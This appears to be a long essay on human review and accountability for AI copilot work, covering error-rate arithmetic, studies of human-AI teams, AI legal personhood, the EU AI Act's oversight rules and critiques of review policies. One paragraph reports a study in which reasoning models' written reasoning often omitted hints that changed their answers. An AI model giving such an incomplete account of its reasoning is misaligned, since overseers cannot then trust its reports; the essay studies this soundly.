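5. Reviewing the work is the way to become able to answer for it.

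Whoever releases co-created work should therefore review it, or make sure another person has. The first two premises explain why there is something to check. The third explains why the releaser can't rely on the AI as a law partner might rely on a trusted colleague to defend the clauses she wrote. The last two explain why the need for someone to answer for the work creates a duty to review it.

The argument for review assumes that the copilot shapes the work, which skilled users may deny. Jill could compare her image generator to a camera, which greatly affects a photograph but isn't considered a co-creator. That is a fair point about her picture, and the argument for reviewing it is weaker because she has been checking the image against her own idea all along. But plenty of people use copilots more like Jake, asking for "a polite reply to this complaint" and sending what they get. The copilot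 can also shape only part of a work. Even a careful programmer who specifies exactly what a function should do may leave the copilot to choose how it stores passwords.

Human work also contains many hidden errors, and an experienced doctor does not have a colleague reread every letter. However, she usually knows which parts she was unsure of and can look those up. A model's invented detail may read as confidently as the rest, even in mathematics, where the Leiden Declaration warns of plausible but unreliable arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs. The premise is only that some errors are hidden, so it still holds as models improve. Whether review is worth the trouble depends heavily on how many errors are hidden.

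One objection to the third premise is that a copilot can explain its work, accept a correction and produce a new version in seconds, which some human authors can't do. But explaining is only part of accountability. It also involves penalties, such as losing a professional licence, which a copilot doesn't have. The copilot's explanation may still help a nurse answer for his note if he can tell whether it is true.

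A company can pay for mistakes without understanding them, and might reject the fourth premise for that reason. Manufacturers give refunds for faults that nobody on the staff can explain, and an injured patient may care more about compensation than about the reason for the dose. But a company that has paid what it owes is still accountable for the mistake. A family doctor who rings to ask why the patient is still on 10 mg needs to know that afternoon whether the dose was intended. According to The Aperiodical, the preprint server arXiv explicitly makes authors take full responsibility for the contents of their papers, including plagiarism and incorrect references, however they generated them. The premise is much weaker for something like a packing list, where there is little to explain and nobody is likely to ask.

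The argument depends most on its last premise. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach has always taken an author's name on a paper to mean that the author has verified every claim, number and proof in it, including those a co-author supplied. He applies the same standard to an LLM's contributions. Two computer scientists, Ananth and Sahai, took this approach to a paper for which a model produced the construction and the main proof ideas. Scientific American reports that they refined and verified the work and say they take responsibility for its claims. But a reviewer can also damage good work, and reading the work may not be the best way to check it.

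### When review adds errors

Reviewers sometimes turn a correct output into a wrong one. Let *e* be the copilot's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. After review, the uncorrected errors remain and the spoiled outputs join them, so the final error rate is

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Review reduces errors only if reviewers correct more outputs than they spoil, that is, if *ed* > (1 − *e*)*f*. Correcting an output is also harder than overriding it, since a nurse who overrides a wrong triage score may replace it with another wrong one.

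Suppose a reviewer corrects half the errors and spoils 2% of the correct outputs. The table shows what happens to 10,000 outputs from copilots of different quality.

| Copilot's error rate | Errors before review | Corrected | Spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 180 | 680 |
| 5% | 500 | 250 | 190 | 440 |
| 2% | 200 | 100 | 196 | 296 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 25 | 199 | 224 |

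With these values of *d* and *f*, the same reviewer reduces a 10% error rate to 6.8% but raises a 2% rate to 2.96%. Review stops helping once the copilot's error rate falls below about 3.8%. A better copilot therefore needs a better reviewer if review is to reduce errors. At an error rate of 10%, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong output as to spoil a correct one. At 2%, the reviewer must be more than 49 times as likely.

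A simple count treats all errors as equally bad. A nurse might catch doses that could cause a bleed but introduce the occasional wrong appointment time. In the 2% case, review is still worthwhile if the errors he removes are, on average, at least twice as harmful as those he adds, leaving aside the time it takes. If he tends to catch typing errors and change correct doses, review is worse than the table suggests.

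### Evidence on people and AI together

The evidence up to 2024 gave little reason to assume that adding a person improves results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to outperform the better partner when that was the human, and to do worse when it was the AI. This may be because people who are worse than the AI at a task are often poor at telling its wrong answers from its right ones, so they correct few errors and spoil many good outputs. The experiments predate today's models, which are the better partner at many more tasks.

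Bjerre cites some encouraging later evidence, a 2026 randomised trial of 70 clinicians in which an AI second opinion raised diagnostic accuracy from 75% to 82% while the doctors kept responsibility. The gain is substantial, but the trial compared doctors who had the AI's help with doctors who did not. To know whether the doctor improves on the AI, a hospital would need to compare the pair with the AI working alone. A second opinion also reverses the usual order of review, because the doctor forms a view first and the AI then gives her a reason to reconsider it. The trial therefore supports giving doctors AI advice more than it supports having them check AI drafts.

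Mathematicians have found human-AI combinations useful without measuring them in this way. Ragavan, a researcher who submitted a paper on the same day as Ananth and Sahai, ran a system of four AI agents in two-hour stretches and redirected it after each one. Scientific American reports that after several rounds the system produced a proof he believed and a rough draft, which he reorganised. He could reject a poor direction before it became part of the proof, which someone reading only the finished draft could not have done. But one success is not enough to tell how much his steering contributed.

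Organisations can collect better evidence on their own work. In his Insights@Questrom interview, Tsoukalas recommends auditing how people work with the model as well as the model itself, because people may accept or change its recommendations differently for different groups even when the model looks neutral. Records from these audits would also let a hospital estimate *d* and *f*, if someone establishes which outputs were correct.

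### Checking without reading

Perhaps nobody needs to read the work if a machine can check it. Software can be checked by running tests, and mathematics is increasingly checked through formal proofs, written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can verify every step. In *The Age of the Navigator*, the technology entrepreneur Nova Spivack argues that mathematics grew beyond any one person's understanding decades ago. He thinks people instead trust the verification process and can study results at whatever level of detail is useful, with AI to explain them. Even the Leiden Declaration accepts that a computer can check the correctness of a formalised proof without human oversight.

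OpenAI did something close to this in August 2026, when it released its ten results with Lean certificates. Finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in computing at OpenAI's usual prices, and the paper was nearly 250 pages long. Spivack is right that a certificate is better than a tired reader for checking whether a theorem follows from its assumptions, and a reviewer who reread each step by eye would add little.

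Mathematicians who did read the paper found a different problem. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing them. One was a better estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in high-dimensional spaces. According to Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University, it depended on an argument that he and a collaborator had published in 2016 and that the paper presented as its own. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a mathematician at Cambridge, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute ideas in the paper, and blamed the company's publicity for understating others' progress. OpenAI later corrected its announcement.

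A proof checker could not have caught this, because an argument is equally valid whoever published it first. The checker also cannot check whether the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended. According to the declaration, much of the difficulty lies in translating between the computer's version of a concept and the human one. Mathematicians are still repairing incomplete citations and unclear proofs in OpenAI's later write-ups, through a project that Terence Tao announced in October (Torres, 2026, *No. 031*).

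Software tests have the same limits. A test can show that a payroll program applies the overtime rule in the test, but someone has to know whether that rule matches the employees' contracts. Automated checks can therefore replace a person's reading for whatever they actually check, but a person still has to review the choice of checks and anything important they leave out.

### Two reasons to review

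People review work partly to improve its quality and partly so that someone is accountable for it. The calculation above shows that review can make quality worse. If a copilot is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers' edits would raise that to 2.96%, a hospital that cares only about the number of errors should not let reviewers edit the copilot's drafts.

It would still need someone who could answer for the notes. A nurse can do that after reading a draft, checking it against the chart and understanding the reason for each drug recommendation, even if he edits nothing. If he thinks something is wrong, he can ask a pharmacist to confirm it before anyone edits the note. Suppose that with this extra step he corrects half of the errors but spoils only 0.1% of the correct notes, down from 2%. The final error rate is then about 1.1%, lower than the copilot's own. The damage in the original calculation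 came from his edits, which reading a draft does not require.

However, accountability does not justify every review. A nurse who reads a note without understanding it cannot explain the dose. Not every output needs individual review, either. If a clinic sends 50,000 appointment reminders a month, its manager can answer for a wrong one by explaining how the system works, what tests it passed and how staff sample the messages. Reviewing the process is enough for reminders because a patient can correct a mistake with a phone call. A discharge note needs individual review because a family doctor who calls about the dose needs to know why this patient is taking it.

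## Whether a copilot can be held accountable

If the family doctor calls about the apixaban dose while the nurse is off duty, a colleague could put the doctor's question to the copilot. It would reply within seconds, probably with an apology and a corrected note. The argument for review was based on the assumption that such a reply does not amount to answering for the error. That assumption needs a closer look because some philosophers and lawyers think an AI system could have duties of its own.

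### What accountability asks of its bearer

Anyone who has to justify their conduct to someone with power over them must be able to do four things:

1. give a truthful account of what happened and why
2. respond to reasons, including reasons to think they were wrong
3. suffer or pay the consequences
4. change their conduct afterwards

The nurse can admit that he never opened the medication chart, see why he should have, accept a warning, and open the chart next time.

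A copilot can give an account of its output. If a colleague asks why a draft says 10 mg, the copilot may reply that an early entry in the notes gives that dose, and the colleague can look up the entry. But the copilot generates this reply after the fact, and it may not describe the computation that produced the dose. A model that no longer has the notes can give an equally confident explanation.

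Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like better evidence because it comes first. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in the written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are long out of date and newer ones may do better, but the result is a good reason not to take stated reasoning on trust.

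Logs are more reliable on the facts. A good log shows which notes the software sent to the model, which draft came back, and who signed it. It does not show why the model gave the older dose, and someone has to keep the log, read it and vouch that it is complete. So the hospital gives the account, using the log as evidence.

Copilots come closest to meeting the second condition. A decent model will change the dose to 5 mg when told that the patient started her tablets eight days ago. It should also reject bad reasons for a change, such as a nurse's mistaken belief that the higher dose lasts a month. A hospital could test this by repeatedly raising one sound and one unsound objection to the same draft and counting how often only the sound one changes it. If a model passed, its corrections would deserve some trust, but nobody would gain any leverage over it.

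Copilots fall furthest short of accountability in facing consequences. Only something that can be made worse off can suffer a penalty, and nobody has shown that a copilot can be. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a manager as saying, "It's not like we're going to penalize the AI". Developers do train models with rewards and penalties, but these penalties are numbers they use to adjust the model, and someone the copilot has harmed, such as an injured patient, has no say in them. A copilot could pay compensation without being able to suffer if the law gave it money of its own, but an ordinary workplace copilot owns nothing.

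A copilot will usually change its conduct when corrected, for the rest of the conversation. The correction won't carry over to the next patient's note unless someone has saved it, perhaps as a standing instruction to count the days since the first tablet. The provider can also retrain the model, which may change its behaviour in every hospital at once, as no warning to a nurse could. But the provider decides whether and when to retrain, and it may instead substitute a different model under the same product name. Nobody could then hold the model that wrote 10 mg to account.

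In each of these partial cases, a person or company does what the copilot can't. The hospital keeps the log, the provider retrains the model, and one of them pays any compensation.

### The analogy with corporations

Courts fine companies and hold them to their contracts, even though a company cannot be imprisoned and, as far as anyone knows, has no feelings. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List argues that an organisation can be a responsible agent without being conscious, provided it faces choices that matter morally, can judge its options in the light of reasons, and controls which option it takes. On his view, an AI system could in principle meet the same conditions, so it could be responsible in the same way.

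List defends this tentatively, as a possibility. His practical proposal is more cautious, and says that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to work as moral agents, or if someone has agreed in advance to take on the liability.

The analogy works well for consciousness but less well for sanctions. A fine influences a hospital because it worries directors who may lose their bonuses or jobs and who can order the wards to change. A copilot has no directors inside it, and the people who could respond to a fine work for the provider and the deployer, where the law can already hold them to account. A defender of List might reply that worry does not matter if the system reliably behaves better after a penalty. If a copilot did that, one objection to holding it accountable would be much weaker. But engineers would have made it reliable,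 and people would want an explanation from them when it failed.

### Legal personality with money behind it

Lawyers can avoid the question of whether a copilot has a mind. Legal personality is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, which usually includes owning property, suing and being sued. In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), Lawrence Solum considered whether an AI could serve as a trustee. To address the worry that it could not pay compensation, he suggested that it could carry insurance. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause, but the EU's AI Act does not include this status.

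For the discharge note, the scheme might require the copilot to have its own insurance policy for, say, $5 million. A patient with a bleed could claim on it without first working out whether the model, the hospital's set-up or the nurse's signature was most to blame. That would help her, but a legislature could get her the same money by requiring the hospital or the provider to insure, much as it requires motorists to insure without making cars legal persons.

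Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Google DeepMind researchers, offer a more recent defence in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer to solve practical problems. Societies can also confer some of these without the others. For example, they might let an AI make contracts and face sanctions for breaking them, without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

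The pragmatic case for personhood is most persuasive for an agent whose owner nobody can find, for example one that keeps trading after the company that launched it has dissolved. Admiralty law has long dealt with a similar problem by letting creditors sue and seize a ship when its owner is out of reach. A court could likewise seize any money the agent has in an account. But the nurse's employer and the hospital's software vendor are both known, so the argument has little to offer for the ordinary workplace copilot.

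### Shields for companies

Personhood could also do harm. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017), in *Of, for, and by the people*, warn that companies could use artificial persons to escape liability. A provider might place its riskiest product in a legal person with almost no assets, leaving injured patients to sue that entity. Compulsory insurance would guarantee patients some compensation, but if the copilot were the only possible defendant, they would bear any loss above the policy's limit. A fair scheme would have to let patients sue the provider and the deployer as well. Where both can pay, it is hard to see what making the copilot a defendant adds.

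Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho denied it in a 2022 law, and North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. In 2024, Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI and a list of other things, including weather, plants and astronomical objects. The list suggests that legislators were also thinking of campaigns for the rights of rivers and animals. Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in 2025, would also declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying or running a company.

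Laws like these prevent a copilot from becoming a defendant, but they don't specify which person or company should pay. They also don't govern how people at work think about the software, so a company can still treat a copilot as an accountable colleague.

Many firms now treat AI agents like employees. A logistics executive told Wiles and colleagues about an AI agent with a job description that "has KPIs it needs to hit", meaning performance targets. Matthew Kropp of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), one of Wiles's co-authors, objects to this way of thinking, telling Rogelberg (2026) in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* that "There's no performance reviews for AI". Some firms evidently do hold something like them, but his point still holds because missing a target has no consequences for the agent. People may also check the agent's work less carefully if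 they feel that the software shares the responsibility.

### Calling the software an employee

Wiles and colleagues tested this with managers in human resources and finance. Of the 1,261 managers they surveyed, 31% said their leadership presents AI as a teammate or employee, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on a chart of its staff or workflow. About a week later, 857 came back for an experiment, and 813 passed an attention check. The experiment ran in January 2026, according to its public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026).

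Each manager had 20 minutes to review as many of five documents as possible. The documents were job descriptions or budgets with planted errors. Managers in the same field saw the same documents, but the researchers randomly assigned each manager one of three stories about where the documents came from. Some managers read that they had used an AI tool to draft them. Others read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and the rest read that they came from Alex, a human employee who reported to them.

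The main measure was an accuracy score known as F1. If *R* is the share of the planted errors that a manager found, and *P* the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors, the score is

2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

It falls when a manager misses errors or flags things that were fine. The researchers then asked managers whether they wanted someone else to review the documents too. Nearly everyone said yes when nothing was at stake, so the researchers added stakes. Managers who asked for a second reviewer gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more. Finally, the managers divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, their leadership, the AI system and others.

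Across the full sample, the differences between the AI tool and ALEX-3 on these measures were small and not statistically significant. The larger effects appeared only among managers whose companies already had AI agents on the chart.

| Measure | AI tool, all managers | Change with ALEX-3 | AI tool, firms with AI on the chart | Change with ALEX-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score (out of 100) | 48 | −0.4 | 44 | −6.9 |
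| Planted errors found | 41% | −0.4 points | 37% | −7.1 points |
| Asked for a second reviewer, with stakes | 46% | +2.6 points | 50% | +22.1 points |
| Accountability given to themselves | 59% | −1.7 points | 51% | −9.3 points |
| Accountability given to the AI system | 14% | +3.2 points | 19% | +8.4 points |

The table also explains why two headline figures are in circulation. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, an article for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, reports a 16% fall in "monitoring intensity". This is the fall in the accuracy score (6.9 is about 16% of 44), which measures how well people reviewed, not necessarily how hard they tried. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* reports 18% fewer errors identified. The nearest match is the share of errors found, which fell by about 19% in the draft paper, so BCG may have used another version of the analysis.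 Krass explains that the effect comes from a subgroup, but BCG mentions only "more than 1,200 managers", which makes the finding sound far more general than it is.

If 23% of the final sample had AI on the chart, the subgroup contained about 190 managers, or roughly 60 for each label. The public registration doesn't mention the comparison and the detailed analysis plan is private, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers chose it in advance. They do have a sensible reason for it, since "AI employee" may sound like a gimmick to people whose companies have none. They also checked whether daily AI use, working in the technology industry or firm size would produce the same pattern, and none did. The contrast with other firms was clearest for requests for a second reviewer, reasonably clear for accuracy, and weaker for accountability, where it was significant only at the loose 10% level.

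The stories also differed in more than the label. Finance managers in the tool group read that they had recently started using the software, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. A manager might reasonably be a little less careful with a system the team has used for that long. The tool group also read that they had drafted the documents with the software's help, whereas ALEX-3 had drafted them for the manager. That difference is close to what the researchers wanted to study, but a company could also tell its staff "you wrote this" about an AI agent's work.

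In *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles explains the result with the example of a spreadsheet. People who find a mistake in a spreadsheet assume they made it, she says, but if they called it Steve, they might come to believe that Steve made it. One manager told the researchers that when an agent called Kevin makes errors, colleagues ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" Kropp also sees the requests for a second reviewer as "passing the buck".

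Those requests for a second reviewer may have been justified. Managers in these firms found only 37% of the errors even under the tool label, so most of them probably did need one. With ALEX-3, their decisions about whether to ask also matched their performance more often, perhaps because they knew they had checked badly. Asking still makes work for a colleague, but it is better than signing after a poor check.

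Some reports claim more than the draft paper found. Krass writes that managers took most care when they thought a human had done the work, but in the full sample, accuracy was practically the same under the human label as under the AI tool label. Rogelberg reports that the AI employee label raised fears of being replaced and lowered trust in the employer's use of AI, but the draft found no effect of the label on job worries. In its survey, managers whose leaders talk about AI as a teammate tended to be more worried and less trusting, but this is a correlation and might have other causes.

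The experiment gives hospitals a modest reason not to list the drafting software as a member of the ward team, and a stronger reason to name the person accountable for it. Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner. Assigning one takes little effort and would be worthwhile even if the subgroup result were due to chance.

### A partner instead of an employee

If the metaphor "employee" makes some people less careful, another might make them work better. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) tested "thought partner" on 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc. during a day of AI training. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells the copilot that all the participants used.

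The employees worked in 194 pairs, half in the morning and half in the afternoon. The morning group had ordinary training on Microsoft Copilot's features. The afternoon group learned to treat Copilot as a thought partner, or a "smart intern", and practised refining its answers over several rounds. Each person then wrote a response to three concerns about AI at Gap (privacy, job losses and energy use), and another AI model graded it out of 20.

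The partner group averaged 18.1 and the others 17.3, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.223). More of the partner group got full marks, 77% against 62%, but the researchers chose to look at perfect scores only after seeing that 68% of all the documents had one. Also, 55% of the partner group and 37% of the others never submitted anything, so the two sets of documents may come from different kinds of people. The time of day and an earlier exercise might also have affected the results. In that exercise, the afternoon pairs had to follow a demanding routine for working with Copilot together. Many couldn't manage it, and those who finished produced worse documents than the morning pairs.

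The training didn't clearly change the belief it was aimed at, either. Agreement that AI is a thought partner rose a little more in the partner group, but not significantly. The study didn't measure whether people caught Copilot's errors or felt answerable for them, so it can't show that "partner" is a safer word than "employee". Together, the two experiments suggest that a new name has little effect by itself but may matter more where a company has built its procedures around it.

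### Completing a task and governing people

In November 2026, the heads of AI companies argued over a broader version of this question. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that many people at Anthropic think humanity should hand some decisions to AI once it far surpasses human intelligence. The article quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as wanting to turn over "life-critical, safety-critical cases", though he had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they decide worse. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Sam Altman of OpenAI also defended human agency.

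Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a task from start to finish, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thinks the second is often desirable but would slow or stop it in some cases, including where AI helps build more powerful AI without adequate human supervision. Axios stood by its report. Mills (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans like "AI should be just a tool" without building anything different. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei, Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender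 human free will’*.

Amodei's distinction between completing tasks and governing people is useful for copilots. A system can complete a whole task while a person or company remains accountable for the result, as a hospital does for an automated appointment reminder. But people who are governed need to be able to contest the rules and remove whoever makes them, and they cannot remove a model by voting.

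The two are harder to separate when many organisations use the same system. A copilot that screens one rental application is completing a task. If most landlords in a city use it and follow its refusals as closely as German lenders followed SCHUFA's scores, it largely determines who can live there, although no landlord decided to give it that power. A rejected applicant could ask a landlord to explain the refusal, but he could answer only for his own flat.

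## What makes human review meaningful

If only people and companies can answer for a copilot's output, someone has to review that output and be able to change it. The nurse's signature on the discharge note was only a sign-off, a recorded approval, of a dose he had never checked. Meaningful review is done by a person with the knowledge, time, authority and motive to find errors and change the outcome.

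Monitoring, audit and appeal are other safeguards that are easy to confuse with review. A hospital monitors the copilot when it counts wrong doses across a thousand notes. An inspector audits the ward by checking later whether it followed its own rules. A patient appeals when she asks someone to reconsider a decision about her. Monitoring can reveal patterns no single nurse would notice, such as a model always picking the older of two doses, but none of the three safeguards would have stopped this patient's prescription.

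*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions in radiology. A radiologist corrects one patient's report, a system designer looks for declining performance over many reports, and a compliance officer enforces the hospital's legal obligations. All three count as oversight in the paper, but only the radiologist's task is review in the sense used here.

### Four conditions

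In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) define a person's oversight as effective if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They use "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms, and they assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk.

Causal power means that the reviewer can make a difference to whatever is at risk. The nurse has it because he can change 10 mg to 5 mg or refuse to sign. He would lose it if an agent had already sent the prescription, or if correcting the note left the old dose in the pharmacy's system. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to give the reviewer influence, like a stop button that doesn't work. An unattractive option still gives the reviewer real influence. Throwing the draft away and writing the note from scratch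 would take the nurse much of the afternoon, but it would get the dose right.

Epistemic access means "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". The nurse needs to know that the dose of apixaban drops after seven days, when this patient started taking it, and how to correct the draft. He doesn't need to know how a language model works, though it would help to know that this one sometimes copies an outdated entry. Despite the word "access", the definition requires him to have the knowledge, not just a chart within reach, and he never opened the chart. Sterz and colleagues also hold that nobody is morally responsible without such knowledge. Read literally, this would excuse the nurse because he did not look, which is hard to accept.

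Self-control means that the reviewer can choose any of the available actions and carry it out, which includes being able to pay attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. A nurse on his thirtieth note, eleven hours into a shift, may have similar trouble paying attention.

The last condition, fitting intentions, is that the reviewer wants to reduce the risk and gives other interests their proper weight. The nurse surely wants his patient to be safe, but his manager may want the bed by noon. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must both catch unfair rankings and invite only the best candidates, and who may neglect the first duty to fulfil the second. Accountability can also work against good intentions, for instance when reviewers have to file a report every time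 they override the system. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers cannot stop people with bad intentions, but can make good intentions more likely by making the work more satisfying.

All four conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough. Gaube and colleagues instead judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The two standards can lead to different judgments, since a nurse who meets all four conditions may still miss a wrong dose, and a careless nurse may by chance never encounter one. A hospital needs both standards because it can use the conditions to help find what is wrong with a review and the results to check whether the fix worked.

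### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes some of these conditions law for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Providers can build them into the product or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

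The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table applies this list to the discharge note, as if the hospital's copilot were a high-risk system. It also shows which conditions Sterz and colleagues match to each clause.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | In the nurse's case | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know that drafts can contain outdated doses | Epistemic access |
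| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that a fluent draft invites trust | Epistemic access, self-control |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | See which entry the 10 mg came from | Epistemic access |
| (d) | Decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it | Correct the dose or discard the draft | Causal power, self-control |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halt an agent before it sends the prescription | Causal power, self-control |

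Clause (b) requires only awareness of automation bias, and a nurse can be aware of it and still sign without looking. Sterz and colleagues find it odd that the law singles out this one bias when exhaustion and low motivation matter too. They also criticise the list for mixing a concrete stop button with a vague duty to enable understanding, and for leaving out the system's inputs. Leaving out inputs would matter a great deal on the ward, where the model's input included both doses and it used the wrong one. The article has almost no counterpart to fitting intentions, since the law deals with what people do. However, the Act's penalties give companies a reason to take oversight seriously.

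For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it has reason to think the system may present a risk as defined in the Act, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases per reviewer. The text does not state that "support" includes enough time to read, but a court could decide that it does.

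### Which copilots, and from when

These duties apply to copilots for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. They also apply to AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products, or is itself such a product. The law firm Cobalt gives medical devices, machinery, lifts and vehicles as examples. A copilot that completes code, drafts contracts for a lawyer or answers office email is normally outside both groups. The discharge-note copilot's mistakes can put someone in hospital, but it is probably outside both groups too, unless it counts as a medical device.

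General-purpose tools are harder to classify. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that companies regularly ask whether a product like Microsoft Copilot is high-risk simply because people could use it for any purpose. The Act classifies systems mainly by their intended purpose, so a general office copilot should not become high-risk just because someone could misuse it. But under Article 25, a company that repurposes one to rank job applicants can take on a provider's duties. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of systems that are and are not high-risk, but the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the matter.

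None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The rules for Annex III systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law, but by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one for high-risk systems, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the postponement only gives the EU more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, whereas other critics doubt that its human oversight requirement protects anyone.

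### One button or six

A system can protect people from bad choices by removing those options, but this may also remove the reviewer's reason to feel responsible. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested this with 274 people from an online panel, who oversaw a simulated delivery drone.

Each person watched ten 40-second flight videos. In each, a sound signalled a critical situation, such as bad weather, and ten seconds later the screen showed six possible actions. The person had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left all six actions selectable or greyed out all but four, two or one. The researchers measured accuracy on the first nine flights, in which the correct action always stayed selectable. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone had at least one bad outcome to judge.

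The group with only one selectable action decided faster and more accurately than every other group. The higher accuracy is expected, since that action was the correct one. People in this group also felt less morally responsible, less knowledgeable and less like a cause of the crash, but they did not hold the drone's developer significantly more responsible. The groups with two, four or six actions did not differ significantly in accuracy, speed or felt responsibility.

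Faas and colleagues conclude that designers may remove useless options as long as a meaningful choice remains. They note that a company could abuse this by offering a "pseudo-choice", where the second option is no real alternative, and argue that this should not satisfy the AI Act. Their own experiment may have contained a pseudo-choice. Every participant could reject all the actions, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone.

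The result for two options is more worrying for employers, because people given two options felt about as responsible as those given six, although the AI had already ruled out most of the possibilities. So a reviewer's sense of responsibility is poor evidence of real control. Suppose the nurse's screen offered only "Sign" and "Regenerate", and every new draft repeated the 10 mg. He might well feel responsible for the note, but he could not correct it on that screen.

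The drone task was a simulation, and nobody could lose a job or a licence over a crash. The participants were probably not drone experts, and they rated how responsible they felt, not how responsible they were. The AI also never hid the correct action in the nine flights that counted, so the study cannot show whether people with more choice would have caught its mistakes. A hospital should be cautious about applying the result to nurses, who have patients and professional duties to consider.

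### Does a reviewer make a bad tool acceptable?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that requiring a human reviewer can do harm. He studied 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven asked for human input to be "meaningful" without defining the word precisely.

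He starts from evidence that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect. They often follow wrong advice and override good advice. Explanations can make them trust an algorithm more even when it is wrong, and training does not eliminate automation bias. If so, adding a reviewer makes a flawed tool look safe enough to adopt without making it safe, and when something goes wrong, the people who chose the tool can blame the reviewer.

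Green's clearest example comes from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The police chief insisted the technology had not failed and blamed "a horrible investigation", though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more carefully, but he holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they put such a tool into use.

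Green finds a similar problem in *State v. Loomis*, a case about a score that predicts whether a defendant will offend again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider the score and upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it anyway. Green argues that if the score cannot change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it can, the court has not addressed its own concerns about the score's accuracy.

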